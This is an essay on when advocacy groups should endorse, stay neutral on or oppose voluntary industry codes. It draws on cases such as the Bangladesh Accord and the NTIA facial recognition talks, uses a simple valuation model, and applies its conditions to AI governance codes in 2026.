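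Work on a joint text soon failed. On May 5 the unions issued their own version, now called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and gave companies until May 15 to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothing from Bangladesh, announced on May 13 that it would sign, and more than 40 companies had formally signed by May 23. The unions had dropped a requirement that brands leaving an unsafe factory move their orders to another factory in Bangladesh where possible, and in return companies committed for five years instead of two. But the unions kept independent inspections, publication of the results and an equal share of the seats on the governing committee.

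The accord is a contract between companies and unions, so it was binding without legislation. Unions brought a case under the accord accusing one brand of failing to get its suppliers to fix dangerous factories quickly enough, and in January 2018 the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle.

Walmart and Gap still refused to sign the accord, and in July 2013 they announced their own inspection scheme. In *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart/Gap Plan a Sham* (2013), the International Labor Rights Forum and the Worker Rights Consortium faulted the two companies for refusing a binding agreement. The Forum, under its earlier name, had endorsed the 1998 apparel agreement, while students had founded the Consortium to compete with it. According to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*, the companies' scheme did inspect factories and oversee repairs, as the accord did. But it closed at the end of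 2018, while brands and unions have renewed the accord three times.

By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the current international accord, more than had signed any other version, according to the International Accord. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) shows that by the end of June, inspectors had confirmed fixes for 81% of about 156,000 safety problems at 1,773 Bangladeshi factories. Hundreds of factories have still not finished their repairs. In September, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate an extension of the Bangladesh agreement beyond December 31, 2026, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*.

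Only two companies had signed the binding agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse, even after the Tazreen fire, so refusing weaker offers was not enough to win the accord. But because the campaigners had a draft ready, they could get signatures within a month of the collapse, while companies were under the most pressure. If the campaigners had endorsed the industry's proposal in December, companies could have pointed to that instead of signing.

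### The alcohol pledges in England

When the British government launched the Responsibility Deal in March 2011, it asked health groups as well as companies to sign. Six organisations that had taken part in the alcohol talks refused: Alcohol Concern, the British Association for the Study of the Liver, the British Liver Trust, the British Medical Association, the Institute of Alcohol Studies and the Royal College of Physicians.

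In a joint statement in the Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*, the health organisations that refused to sign objected that the pledges were not specific or measurable. They also complained that officials had not considered the organisations' proposals, which included health warnings on all drinks and an end to advertising based on price. They asked the government to say what it would do if the pledges had not met their objectives after 12 months, and to commit to considering regulation.

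The Deal went ahead with more than 170 companies and only three health groups, according to the BBC's *More groups reject health deal as pledges are unveiled*. Diabetes UK and the British Heart Foundation also refused to sign. The government maintained that the pledges were "not intended to replace Government action" (*Public health responsibility deal*) and later announced more. *New Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges published* reports that Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, credited the industry with taking a billion units of alcohol off the market. The Deal's food pledges, however, probably did little to reduce salt.

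For a while, the advocates who refused seemed to be getting their way on alcohol pricing. In March 2012 the government promised a minimum price for each unit of alcohol, but it dropped the plan in July 2013. Scotland introduced one in 2018 and Wales in 2020, while England still has none (Nesta, *Apply a minimum unit price (MUP) to alcohol in England*). Wales raised its price from 50p to 65p in October 2026 (Senedd Research, *Last orders for cheap alcohol*, 2026). The refusal probably contributed little to these laws. Scottish ministers already wanted a minimum price before the Deal existed, and a legal challenge from the whisky industry delayed their law for years.

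Health warnings have taken even longer. In August 2026, fifteen years after the six groups proposed them, British law still required alcohol labels to show only the volume, strength and main allergens (Hughes, *Will mandatory alcohol labels make a difference?*, 2026). The government has now promised compulsory warnings, but in March officials were still considering what form they should take (Parallel Parliament, *Alcoholic Drinks*, 2026). The groups' refusal kept their names off the pledges, but there is little sign that it sped up the law.

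### The facial recognition talks

In February 2014 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought companies and privacy groups together to write a voluntary code for facial recognition. After 16 months, the nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew. They wanted companies, in many situations, to get people's permission before identifying them. They wrote in *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2015) that industry representatives would not agree to this in any specific case, even for a company identifying strangers by name on a public street.

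The talks continued. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, said that the groups' absence "won't stop us", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Groups Quit US Talks On Facial Recognition Tech*. In June 2016 the remaining participants agreed on recommendations that "encouraged" companies to disclose their practices and consider the risks. The recommendations also encouraged companies that identified people to give them some control over whether outside firms received their data, as Proskauer's *NTIA multistakeholder process finalizes general privacy guidelines for commercial facial recognition use* (2016) explains. None of the recommendations called for companies to get someone's consent before collecting their face data.

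The walkout may have weakened the text, because fewer participants were left to argue for consent. But the privacy groups had already spent 16 months arguing for it without success. In its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), the Consumer Federation of America argued that the feeble result helped make the case for a law.

Congress did not pass a facial recognition law, but by August 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded limits on collecting biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints (Michigan Public, *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*, 2025). Google and Meta had each paid Texas about $1.4 billion to settle privacy claims. In May 2026, Louisiana passed a law requiring companies to get consent before processing biometric data (Venable, *Biometric Data in Focus*, 2026).

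The walkout cannot explain all of this, since Illinois had already passed the strictest of these laws in 2008. The Illinois law lets people sue companies, and Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 after a biometric privacy lawsuit. The privacy groups could risk rejecting a weak national code partly because some states already had stronger rules. In their statement, they pointed out that the industry's position conflicted with existing state law.

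### Two departures from AI groups

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and campaigners. Access Now said it had not found that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes. It also increasingly favoured banning some technologies, such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance, something the partnership was not set up to do.

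The partnership continued and published guidance for developers of large AI models in 2023. The EU's 2024 AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but allows exceptions that Access Now had opposed. Access Now had campaigned with many other groups for a full ban. Leaving the partnership may have freed some of its time for that campaign, but probably made little difference to the law.

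The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers in early 2025, objecting that the draft did not protect people's access to reliable information. The experts finished the code that July without adding this protection. Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with the group's concern, but a chatbot can also misreport the news without manipulating anyone.

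Leaving this process was riskier than leaving the Partnership on AI, because the Commission uses the code to judge whether companies comply with a binding law. Anyone who left lost a chance to influence how that law works in practice. But hundreds of participants were commenting on the drafts, and the experts could ignore any of them.

### How advocates answered the codes of 2026

On September 3, 2026, five sponsors of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked companies for a new voluntary agreement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* called on developers to immediately negotiate limits on the pace of AI development and let third parties verify them. The sponsors said the agreement would not be "a replacement for robust actions" by governments, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

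In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The state sponsors went further by asking the companies to reach an agreement without waiting for the federal government.

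The sponsors were in a stronger position than most advocates because they had already passed laws that would stay in force if the companies refused. Their request still carried some risk because Congress might delay regulation if it expected companies to act, as the government does in Egorov and Harstad's model. A sentence in the sponsors' statement could not prevent that. The statement set no deadline and did not say what the sponsors would do if companies ignored it. The White House accord, signed 26 days later, provided for outside auditors but did not limit the pace of development.

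On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations took a different approach, asking President Trump to release the standards, requirements and structure of the federal government's voluntary system for reviewing new models. Trump had ordered the system in June, but his administration kept the details confidential. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition accepted that some parts might need to stay secret. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They also included the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Consumer Federation of America, which had both walked out of the facial recognition talks.

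The coalition neither endorsed nor rejected the system, but asked for its terms to be published. It argued that secrecy could favour the largest companies over smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules. Asking for publication allowed groups that disagree about regulation to sign the same letter. They also needed to see the terms to judge whether the system deserved their support.

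## When should advocates refuse to endorse a code?

Advocates can endorse a code, endorse it on conditions, stay neutral or oppose it. Neutral groups and opponents both withhold their endorsement, but opposition takes more money and goodwill because it means working to stop the code or discredit it. A neutral group can still question the companies, as the 28 organisations did when they asked President Trump to publish the terms of his government's review system.

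Most of the codes that advocates rejected went ahead without them. A government deciding whether to accept a code can sensibly compare it with having none, but an advocacy group can rarely prevent one, so it has to compare what will happen if it endorses the code with what will happen if it doesn't. Endorsement can improve the code if companies make concessions to get it. It can also make a law less likely if it persuades legislators that the companies have done enough.

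### A code worth having but not worth endorsing

Take the law from the break-even model, which was worth 100 a year and had a 20% yearly rate of passage. At a discount rate of 5%, the prospect of that law is worth 1,600 today. Suppose companies will launch a code whatever advocates do. Without an endorsement the code yields 10 a year, and few legislators take it seriously, so the law's rate only falls to 18%. If respected advocates endorse the code, they win concessions that raise its yield to 15, but opponents of the law can now quote them, and the rate falls to 12%. (These numbers are invented too.)

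| What happens | Code's yearly benefit | Law's yearly rate | Total value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 0 | 20% | 1,600 |
| Advocates refuse and the code goes ahead | 10 | 18% | 1,609 |
| Advocates endorse for small concessions | 15 | 12% | 1,500 |
| Advocates endorse on terms that protect the law | 20 | 16% | 1,619 |

The code that advocates refuse to endorse is slightly better than no code. By endorsing it they make it half as strong again, and still end up 109 worse off. The benefit the code would need, for endorsing to match refusing, is:

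c × (r + λₑ)/(r + λₙ) + L × (λₙ − λₑ)/(r + λₙ)

Here c is the code's yearly benefit without the endorsement, and λₙ and λₑ are the law's yearly rates without and with the endorsement. The first part comes to about 7, and the second, which compensates for delaying the law, comes to about 26. Advocates should therefore refuse to endorse any code worth less than about 33 a year, which is more than three times the benefit of what the companies would do anyway.

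Advocates may therefore gain more by protecting the law than by improving the code. Starting from the endorsed code in the example, raising the law's rate by one percentage point is worth as much as adding almost 5 a year to the code. A promise from companies not to cite the code against legislation, if kept, could be worth more than a tougher safety test.

Advocates can often find out whether a law's opponents are looking for an alternative to point to, even though nobody can estimate the law's chances to within a few percentage points. In California, the committee chair who blocked the leafy greens bills said openly that she preferred the industry's agreement.

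### How long will the protection matter?

A discount rate of 5% suits a harm that continues steadily for decades. If the worst danger may come within a few years, protection that arrives later is worth much less. One way to represent this is to raise the discount rate to 50%. A benefit two years away then counts for a little over a third as much as one today. When a code halves the law's rate from 20% to 10%, the break-even share falls from 40% to about 14%. In the endorsement example, the code needs to yield 18 a year instead of 33.

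These thresholds depend only on the ratio between the law's likelihood and the discount rate, so making the law ten times less likely has the same effect as raising the discount rate tenfold. A short period of danger and a distant law are therefore equally good reasons to endorse the code.

Laws also take time to take effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, as the strongest of three now on offer. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. A code that works now could cover those 18 months.

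However, the chance to legislate can be short too, which is a reason to withhold endorsement. In 1994, American regulators and legislators waited to see what derivatives dealers would do. Control of Congress changed within months, and the next serious attempt to regulate them came four years later. Someone who expects extremely dangerous AI by 2028 has good reason to want a working code in 2027, but equally good reason to seek legislation in that year's session of Congress.

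### Conditions for refusing

Five conditions count in favour of refusing:

1. A stronger law is within reach. It has sponsors and a text, and a plausible route to enough votes.
2. The endorsement is scarce, and opponents of the law will cite it. Approval from a group that has criticised the industry for years is harder to replace than approval from one that praises every initiative.
3. The code comes with legal preemption or a safe harbour, or companies are asking for one.
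4. Nobody outside the companies can verify that they comply.
5. The code sets no date for tightening its requirements.

Advocates should normally refuse to endorse a code when a law is within reach and companies can't easily get approval elsewhere, unless the companies make very large concessions. These two conditions matter mainly in combination. If no law is in prospect, the endorsement has nothing to delay, and if companies can easily get approval elsewhere, one group's signature will hardly change a legislator's mind.

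Preemption or a safe harbour is usually enough reason to refuse to endorse a code, even if the code is otherwise decent, because advocates can withdraw an endorsement in a day but only a legislature can repeal a law that copied the code. Advocates can make an exception if the code is strict and the law protects only companies that an outside reviewer has found to comply, because the protection then rewards safety.

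Advocates have reason to refuse to endorse a code that lacks verification until the companies add it. Without verification, advocates cannot know whether the code yields 15 a year or nothing. Hiring an auditor isn't enough. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clear responsibility for the fixes.

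Setting a date for tightening a code helps a good deal, even if the code starts out weak. In the break-even model, the break-even share fell by two thirds when legislators had a one-in-ten chance each year of restoring a weakened law. A review date gives them such a chance, but only if someone uses it.

### When endorsing is right

The case for endorsing a code is strongest when the code prevents serious harm before any law could and would be weaker or smaller without the endorsement. Brazil's soy moratorium would have met the first condition, since the legislatures of the soy states were moving away from a stricter law. Refusing to support such a code to keep pressure on legislators would have meant losing forest while waiting for a law that was not coming.

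Endorsers may also get access to information. In the example, endorsing for small concessions would break even if what they learned inside the process let them win a law about 8% stronger than they otherwise could.

But advocates do not always have to endorse a code to get access to a company. Anthropic let METR see evidence it had withheld from the public, and METR then published a critical review of the company's claims. Before endorsing a code to gain access, advocates should ask whether the companies would accept them as reviewers instead. A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims has a reason to agree even without their endorsement.

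### Endorsements that expire

Conditional support works best when the conditions are public and the endorsement expires automatically. Suppose the endorsement in the example lapses after one year, and the code then drops back to 10 a year while the law's rate recovers to 18%. The loss from endorsing shrinks from 109 to 17, so advocates need only modest concessions to outweigh the loss.

If a group withdraws its endorsement, the law's chances might not fully recover, because the earlier approval may still reassure people, as Kolcava's greenwashing experiment suggests. The group also has to admit that it was wrong, which is hard for staff who negotiated the deal. An automatic end date makes withdrawing easier, because the endorsement then ends unless the group decides to renew it.

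A group can go further and publish the events that would end its support early. For a code on AI, suitable triggers might be:

- A company misses a deadline in the code by more than 30 days.
- A company does not publish a summary of its outside audit within a year.
- A company, or a trade association it funds, cites the code as a reason to oppose a particular bill.

An outsider can check each of these triggers without judging whether a company has acted "responsibly". The last trigger matters most because it addresses the biggest drawback of endorsing. It is also the one companies can evade most easily, since they often lobby in private. The health groups that refused to sign England's alcohol pledges had asked the government for a similar trigger.

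### Can moderate and radical groups divide the work?

Some advocacy groups can negotiate with companies while others campaign for a law, and each may help the other. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radical groups on its moderates the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose during the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent, apparently because donors preferred to deal with the moderates.

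Experiments and surveys give some support to this. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described animal rights or climate groups to 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, used surveys taken before and after climate protesters blocked London's M25 motorway in 2022. It reported that people who became more aware of the protesters also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which had not taken part.

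These results apply only loosely to codes. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics caused the effect, while a radical agenda did not. A group that refuses to endorse a code is only taking a stricter position. The studies also measured money and sympathy for moderate groups, not the terms those groups won from companies. The US apparel campaign is a closer match, because the groups that stayed in the Fair Labor Association probably found it easier to change its monitoring rules once students set up a rival body.

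Dividing the work can also go badly wrong, because companies may need only one respected name. Suppose a single endorsement is enough to cut the law's rate to 12%. A second group that expects this may as well endorse too if doing so will get a better code. At that rate, a code worth 15 a year gives a total of 1,500, while one worth 10 gives 1,471. If every group reasons this way, they all endorse and get 1,500, when they could have had 1,609 by refusing together.

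Groups can avoid this by agreeing on minimum terms before companies approach them one at a time, even if they agree on little else. The AI movement ranges from METR, which tests models with companies' cooperation, to Team Human, a public campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe as demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Both kinds of group could promise not to endorse any code under which audits are kept secret.

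### Applying the conditions to four AI codes

The conditions give different answers for the four main kinds of AI code, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Condition for refusing | White House accord | Planned standards authority | EU code of practice | One company's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger law is within reach | Possibly, from 2027 | Possibly, from 2027 | Already in force | Possibly, but one framework hardly affects it |
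| Opponents would cite a scarce endorsement | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Sometimes |
| Preemption or safe harbour | Not now | Not now | Partly | Not now |
| Outsiders cannot verify compliance | Yes | Undecided | No, the Commission can | Mostly |
| No date for tightening | Yes | Undecided | Matters less, since the law binds | Yes |

Advocates should stay neutral on the White House accord. It does some good. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's main policy statement does not mention external audits, so the accord may lead Meta to hire an auditor that it would not otherwise have hired. But the accord already has the president's support and lacks only the approval of independent safety groups, which makes their endorsement unusually valuable to anyone arguing that no law is needed.

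A stronger law has become more plausible since September. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Any bill would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law in 2027 is therefore unlikely, but it is still plausible enough that advocates should not reduce its chances by endorsing an accord that will go ahead anyway.

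Advocates would also gain little by opposing the accord. Critics attacked it as "self-policing" on the day it was signed, as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports, and the companies carried on. Holding the companies to their dates is more useful. Each company has promised that by December 31 it will hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31 it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In January, advocates can ask every company who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and what it will publish.

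Advocates could reasonably offer conditional support if the companies set a date for finishing the audits, published the findings and promised not to use the accord against legislation. They should start opposing the accord if Congress proposes to override state laws for companies that follow it, or if senators begin to cite it as a reason to wait.

Advocates have the most bargaining power over the proposed standards authority, because its terms are not settled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

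*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier promises and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be covered at first.

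The same account names two possible science advisers, Paul Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Few endorsements of this kind are available. People take METR's reviews seriously partly because it is independent of the companies, and its judgment of a body would be harder to trust if its founder advised that body.

Experts disagree about whether such a body needs a government regulator above it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Gadinis is right that a president could misuse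 such a regulator, but a body free of the White House can still depend on the companies that founded it. Its members can also gain too much influence over how it polices them, as Nasdaq's dealers did.

Advocates should offer to support the authority on three conditions and withhold their endorsement until it meets them. First, it should publish its findings, including failures. Second, it should assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy plan already includes random assignment. Third, the authority's founders should publicly back a law that puts it under a regulator, as the SEC supervises FINRA. Under Google's proposal, auditors would begin by checking whether a company followed its stated process, which would not be enough if that process required little.

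Advocates should refuse to endorse the code if the authority launches with secret results. A law that made membership compulsory would justify full endorsement. Refusing would not end every delay, because the White House reportedly told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. This delay is similar to the waiting that Egorov and Harstad describe, and it began before there was a code to endorse.

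Advocates should generally endorse the EU code of practice and push companies to sign it. The law behind it already binds developers, so support for the code cannot delay that law, and the Commission can check compliance and impose fines. But a lenient code could make a binding duty easier to satisfy, so supporters should keep criticising its gaps, such as its handling of the risk to reliable information, which led Reporters Without Borders to leave the drafting. This advice would change if the Commission let clear breaches go unpunished for several years, or if governments used the code to argue for weakening the law.

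Advocates should praise or criticise what a company does under its own framework, rather than endorse or oppose the framework as a whole. OpenAI deserved credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but saying so does not imply that its framework is adequate. A company can also rewrite its framework after receiving praise, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

Praising one company probably poses little risk to legislation, since reading about a single company's efforts did not reduce support for regulation in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Advocates might do better to put some of the effort they would spend judging frameworks into the laws that now require them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

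Advocates would be justified in taking a firmer position in two cases. If a company gave outside reviewers lasting access, let them publish freely and supported a law stricter than its own framework, advocates could endorse the framework as an example for others. If the company asked legislators to make its framework the legal standard, or to shield it from liability if it followed one, advocates should oppose the framework as they would a weak industry code.
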